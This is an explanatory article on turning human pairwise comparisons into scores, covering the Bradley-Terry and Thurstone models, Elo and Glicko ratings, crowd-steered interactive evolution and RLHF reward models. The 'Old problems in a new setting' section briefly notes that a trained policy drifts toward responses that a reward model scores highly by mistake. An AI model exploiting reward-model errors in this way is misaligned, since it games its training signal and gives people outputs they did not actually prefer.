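# Turning noisy human comparisons into scores: Bradley-Terry ranking, crowd-steered evolution and reward models

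## Ranking things by asking people which of two is better

Paired comparison measures things that have no natural unit, such as the taste of roast pork, the quality of a drawing or the helpfulness of a written answer. A person, called a rater, compares two items and picks the better one. A statistical procedure can then turn many comparisons, usually from many raters, into a ranking, a choice of which items to keep, or a rule for judging items that nobody has compared yet.

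Three practices use votes of this kind. Statisticians have used them since the 1920s to rank a fixed list of items, such as chess players or wines. In interactive evolution, which dates from the 1980s, a computer program breeds pictures, tunes or designs, and people choose which ones the program breeds from next. Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots, use comparisons to train a second network, the reward model, to predict which response people would prefer. They then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. This method took roughly its present form in 2017.

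### Why not simply ask for grades?

Taste panels graded samples for years, but panel members may not all use a scale in the same way, as the statistician Ralph Bradley pointed out in *Some Statistical Methods in Taste Testing and Quality Evaluation* (1953). Some spread their scores over the whole range, and others keep to one part of it. Bradley quoted two food researchers, Harrison and Elder, who called the numerical scale a "rubber yardstick" because a wide gap between the scores of two samples would shrink once the tasters had a third, better sample. Reference samples with fixed scores help, but tasters tire, so each reference sample reduces the number of test samples they can judge.

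The problem also occurs outside food. According to *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017), which covers subjects such as image quality, scales differ between participants even after careful training, and one participant's scale can shift from day to day. Comparisons avoid this because a rater who grades everything between 6 and 8 can still agree with a rater who uses the full range that A is better than B.

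One argument for grades is that they ought to hold at least as much information as comparisons, since anyone can turn two grades into a comparison by checking which is higher, but nobody can recover the two grades from the comparison. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested this in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* using Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They set seven tasks, each for 100 people, and randomly assigned each person either to give numbers or to say which of two items had the larger number. Then they converted the numbers into comparisons and counted the errors in both sets.

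| Task | Errors, comparing | Errors, grading | Median time, comparing | Median time, grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Counting spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
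| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing did better in every row, by margins ranging from 2 points for taglines to 29 for distances. (Taglines and search results have no right answer, so those rows count how often raters disagreed with one another.) Shah and colleagues think people do not compare two things by grading each in their heads and then checking the numbers, which is why they reject the tempting argument. The time figures probably make comparing look somewhat faster than it is, because they cover the whole task and the comparing version, which put the questions in pairs, presumably asked for about half as many answers.

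Comparisons can produce fewer errors per answer than grades and still give less accurate scores, because a comparison carries only one bit of information, much less than a grade out of 100. So Shah and colleagues also analysed the worst-case error of the best possible estimate in each format. With *n* grades spread evenly over *d* items, the expected squared error for each item is *dσ*²/*n*, where *σ* measures the noise in a single grade. For comparisons, they proved upper and lower limits of the same form, with the noise of a single comparison in place of *σ* and multipliers that depend on how widely the items can differ in quality. Adding more answers or more items therefore doesn't in itself favour either format. The better choice depends on how noisy a single answer is in each, and the practical advice is to try both on a few items whose true values are known.

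Comparisons also have drawbacks. The number of possible pairs grows quickly, because *n* items make *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. In the experiment in *Pairwise, Magnitude, or Stars* (2016), judging ten paintings took crowd workers 10 star ratings or 45 comparisons. A more basic limit is that a comparison shows only which item is better, not whether either is good. *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), a study of computer-generated gestures, gives the example of a poor method that beats a very poor one by a wide margin.

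Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, combine the two formats for this reason. A thumbs-up can mean different things to different people, but a few are enough for a first sorting of good from bad, and comparisons can then settle the close calls near the cut-off. In simulations, the combination beat the few existing methods for the same task. It seems the right approach for picking the best handful from a large pool. But scores based only on comparisons cannot show that all the options are bad.

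### A fixed list and a table of scores

Louis Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, wanted to measure qualities such as the excellence of handwriting and of children's drawings. *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) starts from the fact that one observer, shown the same pair on different occasions, does not always give the same answer. Thurstone used this inconsistency to measure how far apart two items are. If A beats B in 99 trials out of 100, they must be far apart, and if A wins only 55, they must be close together. He assumed that the impression an item makes varies around a typical value along a bell curve, and used the proportion of wins to calculate the distance between the two typical values.

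The mathematician Ernst Zermelo came to the subject from chess in *The Evaluation of Tournament Results as a Maximization Problem in Probability Theory*, which later authors date to either 1928 or 1929. Counting wins ranks players well enough when everyone has played everyone else equally often, but Zermelo observed that it fails completely when a tournament breaks off early and some players have had more games than others. He instead gave each player an unknown strength and looked for the strengths that make the actual results most probable. He tried the method on the New York tournament of 1924. Its winner, Emanuel Lasker, a mathematician and former world champion, wrote to him in appreciation.

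Hardly anyone else noticed Zermelo's paper. According to Glickman, in *Introductory note to 1928*, the field stayed mostly inactive for about 25 years, until Bradley and Milton Terry published the same model in 1952, apparently without knowing of Zermelo's work. The model has carried their names since. Arpad Elo's chess ratings, which came into use in the United States in the early 1960s and worldwide in the early 1970s, rest on the same basis. In *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) list wine tasting, university rankings, school assessment and the development of language models among its later uses.

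The method produces a short table of numbers, one for each item. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, works through a taste test of four variants of one product, with 372 comparisons. The fitted numbers for variants 1 to 4 are 0.11, 0.52, 0.23 and 0.14. The predicted chance that one variant beats another is its number divided by the sum of the two, so variant 2 should beat variant 1 about 83% of the time. It actually won 112 of 140 comparisons, or 80%. No taster compared variants 3 and 4, but the same calculation predicts that variant 3 should win about 62% of the time. Taking logarithms turns these numbers into scores whose differences predict the votes, which is the form that reward models use. A manufacturer can use such a table to pick a recipe, and a chess federation can use one to rate its players.

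### A population and a set of parents

Evolutionary algorithms are computer searches modelled on natural selection. They describe each candidate solution by a list of numbers, its genes. A formula called the fitness function grades the candidates, and the better ones reproduce. For a picture or a tune nobody can write down the formula. Interactive evolution, as Takagi (2001), in *Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, defines it, puts a human user in its place. The basic loop is short:

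1. The program builds a first set of candidates from different genes and shows or plays them to the user.
2. The user picks the ones they like. (In some systems the user rates each candidate instead.)
3. The program takes the chosen candidates as parents, copies their genes with small random changes, often mixing the genes of two parents, and builds the next generation from the copies.
4. The user chooses again, and the loop repeats until they are satisfied or have had enough.

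Takagi traces the field to the biologist Richard Dawkins and his book *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986). Dawkins wrote a program that drew branching figures he called biomorphs, to show readers how small changes, selected over and over, can add up to complex forms. Each biomorph had nine whole-number genes. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* (Martin, Camargo and Louis, 2024) explains that eight of them set the directions and lengths of the lines and the ninth set how many times the figure branched. A mutation moved one gene up or down by one step. The screen showed a parent surrounded by fourteen offspring. When the user clicked on one, it glided to the centre and fourteen offspring of its own appeared. Dawkins recalls in *Richard Dawkins reflects on the development of Watchmaker Suite* that he bred shapes that came to look like insects and flowers.

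Clicking one of fourteen candidates on a screen amounts to thirteen comparisons with the same winner, and it leaves the losers unordered. The click selects a set of parents, in this case only one, which is used only to produce the next generation. The user wants the final picture or tune, so there is no need for a table of scores.

Human patience limits the procedure. Takagi reports that users usually last 10 or 20 generations at most, and the program can offer only as many candidates at a time as fit on a screen or, for sounds, as the user can remember. Twenty generations of fourteen biomorphs make 280 drawings. Martin and colleagues counted more than 46 million possible gene combinations, even after restricting each gene to seven or eight values. Many of those combinations produce similar drawings, but a user still sees very little of what the program could draw. Dawkins himself had trouble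 finding a route back to one of his insects.

### A reward model and a score for anything

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Defining that reward is easy for a video game with a points counter but hard for a robot that should scramble an egg. Training takes hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, too much for a person to judge every attempt. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had people judge a small sample of the behaviour, trained a network to predict their judgements, and used its predictions as the reward.

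Three processes ran at the same time. The program acted in its simulated world and adjusted its behaviour to raise the predicted reward. Human raters watched pairs of video clips of that behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better clip. The network that predicted the reward was repeatedly updated to fit all the choices so far. The researchers asked for comparisons because they found them easier for people to give than numerical scores in some settings, and just as useful for learning. Raters took three to five seconds over a typical pair. With about an hour of this feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, and it is unclear how anyone would write a reward for that movement by hand. Christiano and colleagues cite work on learning from human ratings or rankings back to 2011, most of it on much simpler problems, and their own contribution was mainly to scale the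 idea up.

Language models brought the method into wide use, under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the standard pipeline, which starts from a model that has already learned to continue text from a very large collection of writing:

1. People write good answers to a range of prompts, and developers train the model to imitate them.
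2. The model produces several responses to a prompt, and raters say which of two they prefer.
3. Developers fit a reward model to these comparisons. It is often a language model with its final layer removed and a new one in its place that outputs a single number, the score.
4. The language model, now called the policy, writes new responses. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty if the policy drifts too far from the model of step 1.

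Step 1 alone would not be enough, because good written answers are expensive and qualities such as tone or politeness rarely have one correct form. Choosing the better of two answers is often much easier than writing one. In one example from Liu and colleagues, the prompt is a question about who the president of South Africa is. The rater preferred a response that named Cyril Ramaphosa and told the reader to check a recent source over one that just said "Jacob Zuma". Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, train the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

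Step 3 produces a function that scores any response to any prompt, including responses no rater has seen. Developers need this because step 4 requires far more judgements than people could supply.

### Old problems in a new setting

The two older practices ran into most of the difficulties with human votes long ago. Thurstone's observers contradicted themselves, and Takagi's users got tired. Votes can also run in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Raters may also want different things, as in an example from Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper that Bradley retells. Two judges tasted roast pork from pigs on three diets, and each compared every pair of diets five times. The first judge chose diet 1 in one of its ten comparisons, and the second in seven. When the two judges' votes were pooled, the three diets won 8, 12 and 10 times, close enough to suggest that diet made no difference.

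Statisticians and designers of evolutionary systems have developed remedies for these troubles, but for easier problems than training a reward model. In a taste test, people compare the same few items repeatedly, so chance errors tend to cancel out. Someone breeding biomorphs sees every generation and can make up for a bad choice with the next click. A reward model must use votes on old responses to score new ones, and training pushes the policy towards high-scoring responses, including those that score highly by mistake. Liu and colleagues give this as a reason for the penalty in step 4. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting fresh comparisons during training kept their program from exploiting the network's errors. This makes the procedure a little more like Dawkins's, in which a person watches the population as it changes. It is much less clear which of the other methods for handling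 noisy, circular or scarce votes also work for reward models.

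## How the Bradley-Terry model turns votes into scores

Suppose raters compare three drawings, casting ten votes on each pair. Drawing A beats B 7 times, B beats C 7 times, and A beats C 8 times. The order is clearly A, B, C. To find how far apart the drawings are, we fit the Bradley-Terry model by choosing the scores that make all thirty votes most probable.

### From scores to probabilities

Write *s*ᵢ for the score of item *i*. In the model, the probability that *i* beats *j* depends only on the difference between their scores:

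P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ)))

Here exp(*x*) is the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*. Items with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of 1 gives a 73% chance of winning, a lead of 2 gives 88%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. The chance of winning follows an S-shaped curve called the logistic function. It never reaches 100%, so the lower-scored item always has some chance of winning.

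Many authors instead use strengths, like the numbers in Bradley's taste test. Item *i* has strength *p*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ), and the formula becomes *p*ᵢ/(*p*ᵢ + *p*ⱼ).

Adding 10 to every score changes none of the differences between scores, so the probabilities stay the same. The votes therefore determine the gaps between scores but not their overall level, which analysts have to choose. They usually make the scores sum to zero or set one chosen item's score to zero, according to Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, makes the scores sum to zero because an item's strength then equals its odds of beating an average item. Neither convention makes scores from separate studies comparable.

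### Finding the best scores

For any proposed set of scores, the formula gives the probability of each vote. If the votes are independent, multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole record, which statisticians call the likelihood:

P(A beats B)⁷ × P(B beats A)³ × P(B beats C)⁷ × P(C beats B)³ × P(A beats C)⁸ × P(C beats A)²

The best scores make this product as large as possible. Its logarithm, called the log-likelihood, is easier to work with because it is a sum. In general, if *i* beat *j* *w*ᵢⱼ times, the log-likelihood is the sum of *w*ᵢⱼ log P(*i* beats *j*) over all *i* and *j*.

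Now raise A's score very slightly. Each vote that A won against B pushes the log-likelihood up at a rate of 1 − P(A beats B), and each vote that A lost to B pulls it down at a rate of P(A beats B). The ten votes between them contribute 7 × (1 − P(A beats B)) − 3 × P(A beats B), which simplifies to 7 − 10 × P(A beats B). The votes between A and C contribute 8 − 10 × P(A beats C) in the same way. At the maximum these contributions must cancel, so

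10 × P(A beats B) + 10 × P(A beats C) = 15

The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for A, and the right side is the number A had. At the best scores, every item's expected wins equal its observed wins. This is a natural requirement, since we can hardly tell from the results alone that a team should have won more games than it did. Hamilton and colleagues point out that this argument doesn't account for luck, which can distort a short record.

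The example has a shortcut. A won 15 votes, B won 10 and C won 5, so B sits exactly in the middle and the other two lie equally far from it. Setting B's score to 0 leaves one unknown, and the equation above gives a score of about 0.76 for A and −0.76 for C. Longer lists need a computer, and the standard procedure is still the one that Zermelo described. It rearranges the condition on wins into a rule for strengths:

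new *p*ᵢ = (wins of *i*) / (sum over opponents *j* of *n*ᵢⱼ/(*p*ᵢ + *p*ⱼ))

where *n*ᵢⱼ is the number of comparisons between *i* and *j*. The strengths appear on both sides, so the procedure starts with a guess, works out the right-hand side, and uses the result as the next guess:

1. Give every drawing a strength of 1. Each drawing faced two opponents ten times each, so the sum is 10/2 + 10/2 = 10 for all three.
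2. Divide wins by this sum. The strengths become 15/10 = 1.5, 10/10 = 1 and 5/10 = 0.5.
3. Repeat with the new strengths. The second round gives about 1.67, 0.94 and 0.43.
4. Continue until the numbers settle. After about ten rounds, and with B rescaled to 1, the strengths are close to 2.13, 1 and 0.47. Their logarithms are the scores 0.76, 0 and −0.76.

These scores make the thirty votes about 35 times as probable as equal scores would. The log-likelihood has only one peak, so the starting guess doesn't affect the answer. (Sometimes there is no peak at all, for instance when one item has won every vote, and its score then grows without limit.)

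Zermelo's rule can be slow on large data sets. Newman rearranged the same condition into a different rule that reaches the same answer, over a hundred times faster in some cases. On the three drawings, it takes about four rounds instead of ten. Fang and colleagues compared the two rules on simulated votes and on records of tennis matches, monkey fights and algebra tests, and Newman's rule needed fewer passes through the data each time. They warn that Newman's rule should update one item at a time, because updating all the items at once can stop it from settling on an answer when nearly every comparison is between two separate groups of items.

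The fitted scores do not reproduce the votes exactly:

| Pair | Observed win rate | Fitted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 70% | 68.1% |
| B over C | 70% | 68.1% |
| A over C | 80% | 81.9% |

The model has only two independent gaps between scores to fit three win rates, so it generally can't match all three exactly. It multiplies odds along a chain, so if A beats B at 7 to 3 and B beats C at 7 to 3, A should beat C at 49 to 9, or about 84% of the time. The raters preferred A to C only 80% of the time, so the fitted scores are a compromise among the three win rates. With ten votes per pair, chance alone typically moves a win rate by about 14 percentage points, so the fit's misses of 2 points are no reason to doubt the model.

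### Why the logistic curve?

Other S-shaped curves could turn score differences into probabilities. Hamilton and colleagues collected about two dozen arguments that lead to the logistic curve, some much more persuasive than others.

One derivation starts from the assumption that odds multiply. In 1955 the statistician I. J. Good proposed this as the simplest way to make comparisons consistent with one another, and the logistic curve follows from it. The mathematician Thomas Jech later imagined judging A against C only through B. A wins if A beats B and B beats C, C wins if C beats B and B beats A, and any other result is left undecided. The odds of a win for A against a win for C are then the odds of A beating B multiplied by the odds of B beating C. Jech called this the only correct way to compare teams in an incomplete tournament, a claim Hamilton and colleagues find "a little bold".

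The psychologist Duncan Luce reached the same formula in 1959 by assuming that adding a third option does not change the relative chances of choosing the first two. Fang and colleagues note a well-known objection, the red bus–blue bus problem. Suppose half of all commuters drive and half take a red bus, and the city adds an identical blue bus. Under Luce's assumption, the share who drive falls from a half to a third, although drivers have been offered nothing new. The problem arises only with three or more options, so it does not affect votes on pairs, but it does matter when applying the model to a click on one of fourteen biomorphs.

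A third argument uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Many sets of win probabilities would give the drawings 15, 10 and 5 expected wins. The Bradley-Terry probabilities are the set with the highest entropy, which roughly means they add the fewest assumptions beyond the win totals. Hamilton and colleagues consider this argument relevant in more situations than, say, their derivation of the same formula from a sudden-death shoot-out. It seems the best general reason to start with the model, though it is not evidence that real raters behave as the model predicts.

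In Thurstone's older model, where impressions vary along bell curves, the win probability is instead

P(*i* beats *j*) = Φ(*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. The logistic form can come from a similar story. If an impression is the average of many small sensations, it follows a bell curve and Thurstone's model results. If it is the strongest of those sensations, the result is Bradley-Terry.

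For the three drawings, the choice between Thurstone's model and the logistic one makes almost no difference. Thurstone's gives scores of 0.46, 0 and −0.46, which look different only because they are in a different unit. Its predicted win rates are 67.7% for neighbours and 82.1% for A over C, within half a percentage point of the logistic ones. Hamilton and colleagues report that the two models usually fit about equally well.

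The two models' predictions diverge when one item is far better than another. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time. The logistic form predicts that C will beat A about once in 82 comparisons, and Thurstone's predicts about once in 193. Statisticians typically prefer the logistic form because it is easier to compute and because real data contain more upsets than the bell curve predicts, according to *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024). Ease of computation probably matters more in practice, since it takes many votes on lopsided pairs to tell a 1-in-82 upset rate from a 1-in-193 one.

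### When counting wins is enough

The rule for fitting the scores uses each item's total wins and the number of times each pair met, but not which opponents an item beat. Suppose A had beaten B all ten times, B had beaten C all ten times, and A and C had split their votes 5 to 5. The totals would still be 15, 10 and 5, and the scores would still be 0.76, 0 and −0.76, but the model would now fit the votes badly, so it is worth checking fitted win rates against observed ones.

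Hamilton and colleagues credit a 1963 paper by Hans Bühlmann and Peter Huber with showing that no other curve has this property. They consider the property an advantage of the model in sport, because leagues in which every team plays every other team already rank teams by wins.

When every pair of items meets the same number of times, *m*, the model always ranks the items in the same order as their win totals. An item's expected wins are *m* times the sum of its chances of beating each of the others. Adding a 50% chance of beating itself raises every item's sum equally, and it gives all the items the same list of opponents. An item with a higher score has a better chance against every opponent on that list, so it has more expected wins. Since the fitted model's expected wins equal the observed wins, it also has more actual wins. Anyone who needs only the order from a balanced set of votes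 can therefore count wins instead of fitting the model.

The link no longer holds when some pairs are compared more often than others, as Zermelo saw in unfinished tournaments. For example, raters might compare a fourth drawing, D, only with C, and prefer D 8 times out of 10.

| Drawing | Wins | Win rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 75% | 0.76 |
| D | 8 | 80% | 0.63 |
| B | 10 | 50% | 0 |
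| C | 7 | 23% | −0.76 |

Ranking by total wins would put D below B, which is unfair because D had half as many chances to win. Ranking by win rate would put D first, which is unfair to A because D met only the weakest drawing. The model places D between A and B. It also predicts that D would win about 47% of comparisons with A, a pair that no rater has seen. That prediction relies entirely on the chain of votes through C, so its accuracy depends on the model's assumptions.

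### Elo and Glicko

A chess federation that receives new results every day may not want to refit all its ratings each time. Elo's system changes only the ratings of the two players who have just met. If A has rating *R*ᴬ and B has rating *R*ᴮ, A's expected result is

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(*R*ᴬ − *R*ᴮ)/400))

and after the game A's rating rises by *K* × (*S* − *E*), where *S* is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. B's rating falls by the same amount. Beating a much weaker player therefore earns very little. The curve is the Bradley-Terry one in different units, with one unit of score worth about 174 Elo points. Drawing A's lead of 0.76 over B is a lead of about 131 points.

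The update is closely related to the fitting procedure. A win pushes a score up in proportion to 1 minus the predicted chance, and a loss pushes it down in proportion to the predicted chance, exactly as in the derivation above. Elo takes one such step after each game and never returns to it. Király and Qian (2017), in *Modelling Competitive Sports*, identify *K* with what machine-learning researchers call a learning rate. A large *K* follows changes quickly but also reacts to luck, and a small one is steadier but slower. (Elo's original version used the bell curve, and *Simplified Kalman filter for online rating* (2021) shows that it was not quite the corresponding step for Thurstone's model. Today's version almost always uses the logistic curve.)

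Because each step starts from the current ratings, the order of the votes affects the result. Suppose the two drawings, A and B, start at the same rating, *K* is 32, and only the ten votes between them count. A finishes 43 points ahead if its seven wins come before its three losses, and 127 points ahead if the losses come first. A Bradley-Terry fit to these ten votes gives A a lead of 147 points in either case.

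This dependence is useful for chess players, since recent games are a better guide to a player's present skill than old ones. But drawings and language models with fixed weights do not change between votes. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study that ranked language models on Indian languages, used a Bradley-Terry fit for this reason. Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two anonymous language models, also chose Bradley-Terry over Elo for its stability, according to *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025). With a fixed list and a complete record of votes, there is little reason to use Elo except as a quick approximation. Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti (2024), in *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains*, proved that Elo estimates the ratings at a rate competitive with the best methods when Bradley-Terry is the true model.

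An Elo rating also doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. Glickman (2000), in *The Glicko-2 System for Rating Players in Head-to-Head Competition*, calls this the system's fundamental weakness. His own system, Glicko, dates from the mid-1990s and stores each player's rating along with a rating deviation, which measures how uncertain the rating is. Glickman gives the formulas in *Glicko-Boost*. A result moves a player's rating further when that rating is more uncertain, and less far when the opponent's rating is more uncertain. Each result reduces the deviation, and time without play increases it.

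For example, when a player with a deviation of 200 beats an equally rated opponent with a deviation of 50, the formulas add about 86 points to the player's rating and cut the player's deviation to 174. If the player's deviation is already 50, they add only 7 points. This suits a list that keeps gaining new items, because a new item can move quickly to roughly the right place without changing the other items' scores much. Glicko-2 also raises the deviation when results become erratic, in case the player's skill has suddenly changed.

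The second number may not change the final ranking much. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) tested Elo, Glicko and TrueSkill, a similar system originally designed for Xbox games, and found qualitatively similar results in almost all its experiments. All three describe an item's quality mainly with one number.

### What the model takes for granted

A hundred items form 4,950 pairs, each of which could have its own win rate, but the Bradley-Terry model gives each item one score and so describes all the pairs with 99 independent numbers. This lets it predict results for pairs that nobody has compared, but it also rules out some patterns. If A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, A must beat C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. No set of scores can therefore reproduce votes in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A.

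Multiplying the probabilities of the votes assumes that the votes are independent. Ten votes from ten people are closer to independent than ten from one person, who may remember an earlier answer or stick to one habit throughout. *Models for paired comparison data* (Cattelan, 2012) reviews extensions for dependent votes. Fang and colleagues add that the usual theory also assumes the choice of pairs is unrelated to the items' strengths. Organisers often violate this assumption on purpose. Swiss-system chess tournaments, for example, pair players with similar records because close contests are more informative.

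Finally, the formula doesn't account for differences between raters. A 7-to-3 vote for A over B could come from ten people who each lean towards A but might choose either on a given day, or from seven who would always choose A and three who would always choose B. The model gives the same scores in both cases, and a careless rater's vote counts as much as a careful one's. Some extensions let scores vary with the rater, but Fang and colleagues leave them out of their survey because much of the statistical theory behind them is still unsettled.

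## How crowd choices steer an evolutionary search

A Bradley-Terry fit needs a fixed list of items while the votes come in. An evolutionary search replaces its designs every generation, so scores for the current ones would be out of date almost as soon as anyone calculated them.

### One generation, step by step

Miyazaki, Arita and Suzuki (2026), in *An evolutionary model of animats with VLM-based subjective evaluation*, bred virtual soft robots. Each robot is a body of up to 7 by 7 blocks, some of which stretch and shrink to make it move. The genes list the type of each block and the timing of the moving ones. Nine students each guided one population of 30 robots towards movement that looked adorable, weird or solemn. Each generation went as follows:

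1. The program drew two robots at random and showed the student four snapshots of each, one robot above the other.
2. The student picked the robot that better fitted the word.
3. The winner became a parent, and the program drew new pairs until it had 30 parents.
4. The program copied the parents' genes to make the next generation. In 5% of cases it combined two parents, by cutting both lists of genes at the same point and swapping the ends. It also changed each gene at random with a probability of 1%.

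Each student made 600 comparisons over 20 generations. The main experiment ran for 50 generations and used a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) as the judge.

The robots in the students' populations grew more alike over time, about as much as those in the model's populations. A population also grows more alike when the program picks parents at random, because some robots leave no offspring by chance and their genes disappear, so the similarity alone doesn't prove that anyone's choices had an effect. Miyazaki and colleagues therefore ran the search with random choices too. After 50 generations, two robots in the same population differed in about 34 genes on average with random choices, and in fewer than 20 with the model's choices.

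### Why an order is enough

Drawing two candidates and keeping the better one is called tournament selection. Suppose a population has *N* candidates, ranked from 1 (the best) to *N* (the worst), and the judge always picks the one with the better rank. The program holds *N* tournaments, so each candidate takes part in two on average. The candidate with rank *r* beats *N* − *r* of its *N* − 1 possible opponents, so it can expect to become a parent

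2(*N* − *r*)/(*N* − 1)

times. The best candidate becomes a parent twice on average, a middling one once, and the worst never. The formula contains only ranks, so it makes no difference whether the best robot is slightly better than the next one or vastly better.

Some programs instead assign offspring in proportion to grades. If two designs have grades of 8 and 4, the first gets twice as many offspring. If the raters add a point to every grade the next day, the grades become 9 and 5 and the first gets only 1.8 times as many, although nobody has changed their mind about the designs. Tournament selection is unaffected by such shifts, and by the "rubber yardstick" that Bradley's food researchers complained about.

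Scores also don't have to be comparable across generations, because the candidates in generation 5 don't compete with those in generation 4. Some programs do carry a few of the best parents into the next generation, but they can include those parents in the same comparisons as the offspring.

However, the votes can't show whether the designs are improving, because every generation of robots produces 30 wins and 30 losses, even if the robots are getting worse. So Miyazaki and colleagues afterwards had the model compare robots from the first generation with those from the last. The later robots won more often for all five words the researchers tried. For "adorably" and "solemnly", though, swapping the two pictures changed the model's choice almost as often as the model chose the later robot.

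The model that judged these comparisons had also guided the robots' breeding, so the results show that selection worked, but not that people would find the robots adorable. When the students and the model judged the same first-generation pairs, where guessing would give 50% agreement, they agreed on 62% of choices for "weirdly", 56% for "solemnly" and 43% for "adorably".

### Comparing each offspring with its parent

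Takagi and Pallez (2009), in *Paired Comparison-based Interactive Differential Evolution*, let the user compare each new candidate only with its own parent. Their method builds on differential evolution, a search for problems in which the genes are continuous numbers. For each candidate in the population:

1. The program picks two other candidates at random and subtracts the genes of one from those of the other. It multiplies the difference by a fixed weight and adds the result to the genes of a third candidate, called the base. This gives a mutant.
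2. The program makes an offspring that takes some genes from the mutant and the rest from the parent.
3. The user compares the offspring with the parent, and the winner keeps the place in the population.

For example, suppose each design has two genes. The base is (5, 3), the two random candidates are (4, 1) and (2, 2), and the weight is 0.5. Half the difference between the random candidates is (1, −0.5), and adding this to the base gives the mutant (6, 2.5). If the parent is (1, 4), the offspring might take its first gene from the mutant and its second from the parent, which makes it (6, 4). The user sees the designs for (6, 4) and (1, 4) and picks one.

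The changes are large while the candidates are far apart and shrink as the candidates become more alike, so the search takes finer steps as it nears a good design. A population of 16 needs 16 comparisons per generation, and the user never has to rank all 16 designs. Takagi and Pallez expect the method to help most with sounds and films, which a user has to hear or watch one at a time.

They tested its speed on a simulated user, because no person could make thousands of judgements under identical conditions. The simulated user's taste was a landscape with four overlapping peaks of different heights, in 3, 5, 7 or 10 dimensions. In each generation the program divided the range from the worst candidate to the best into five levels, to imitate the coarse grades that people give. Takagi and Pallez ran each search 100 times for 100 generations. They compared their method with three genetic algorithms,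 the more usual kind of evolutionary search:

- In the first, the user grades every candidate.
- In the second, the candidates play a knockout tournament, and a candidate's fitness is the number of rounds it played.
- The third also uses a knockout tournament, but the user says how much better each winner is.

With 16 candidates, differential evolution became significantly better than all three after about 10 generations on the 3-dimensional task and about 40 on the harder tasks. Few human users last 40 generations, so the advantage would come too late on three of the four tasks. Takagi and Pallez nevertheless conclude that their method is faster and easier to use. The speed claim seems too strong for ordinary use, and they assumed that comparing pairs is easy without testing this on people.

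The simulated version is also harder to use with real people, because it uses the best candidate in the population as the base. Comparing each offspring with its parent doesn't reveal which of the 16 survivors is best, so a user might need up to 15 more comparisons per generation to find it, nearly doubling the work. Other versions of differential evolution avoid this by picking the base at random, but they may be slower.

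### Letting a crowd vote on two designs

*Gaze-Voting Interface for Interactive Evolutionary Computation* (Isoda, Takenouchi and Tokumaru, 2018) describes paired comparison voting, in which many people choose between the same two designs. Once enough people have voted, the program mixes the genes of the two designs in proportion to the vote. After a vote of 70 to 30, the new designs take roughly 70% of their genes from the winner. The loser of a close vote still contributes almost half the genes.

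Isoda and colleagues wanted to collect such votes from passers-by without asking them to press anything. They showed 20 people pairs of T-shirts on two screens and found that people preferred the shirt they looked at longer about 63% of the time. Looking time predicted preference only when people were thinking about which shirt they liked. They simulated 1,000 voters to test whether such unreliable votes could steer a search. Each voter's ideal design was a string of 30 ones and zeros that differed from a shared ideal in at most six places.

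When 70% of the votes were accurate, the search started more slowly than with perfect votes but reached the same quality. At about 63% accuracy it improved but stopped at a lower level, and at 52% it hardly improved. The search can therefore tolerate many wrong votes if it runs for enough generations, up to 200 in this simulation. The voters' tastes were also fairly similar, which probably helped. There is less evidence from real crowds, though Fukuoka Institute of Technology's *Let's make design by voting* mentions tests with about 100 voters.

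### Buying ratings

In *Boosting Interactive Evolution using Human Computation Markets*, Lehman and Miikkulainen paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk 5 cents per task to do the selecting. In each task, a rater saw all nine images of one generation and graded each from 1 to 5 for aesthetic appeal. Five people rated each generation and a run lasted ten generations, so each run cost $2.50 in payments to raters. Each method had ten runs. In all, 726 people completed 2,300 tasks, for about $115.

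Although the raters gave grades, the program used only each rater's favourites. It gave each image offspring in proportion to the number of raters who had given it their highest grade. If three raters liked image 4 best and two liked image 7 best, those two images would produce all the offspring, in a ratio of about 3 to 2. A rater who never gives more than a 3 therefore has as much influence as one who gives 5s freely. Lehman and Miikkulainen chose this over averaging to avoid breeding from images that everyone found merely acceptable. They collected full grades partly so that they could compare runs and generations.

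Nobody steered these searches the way Dawkins steered his biomorphs. Of the 620 people who worked on the two image-breeding experiments, 419 did only one task, so they could not have seen the results of their choices. The images still improved, which Lehman and Miikkulainen checked by asking ten other raters to grade the favourite images from the first and last generations of each run, mixed in random order.

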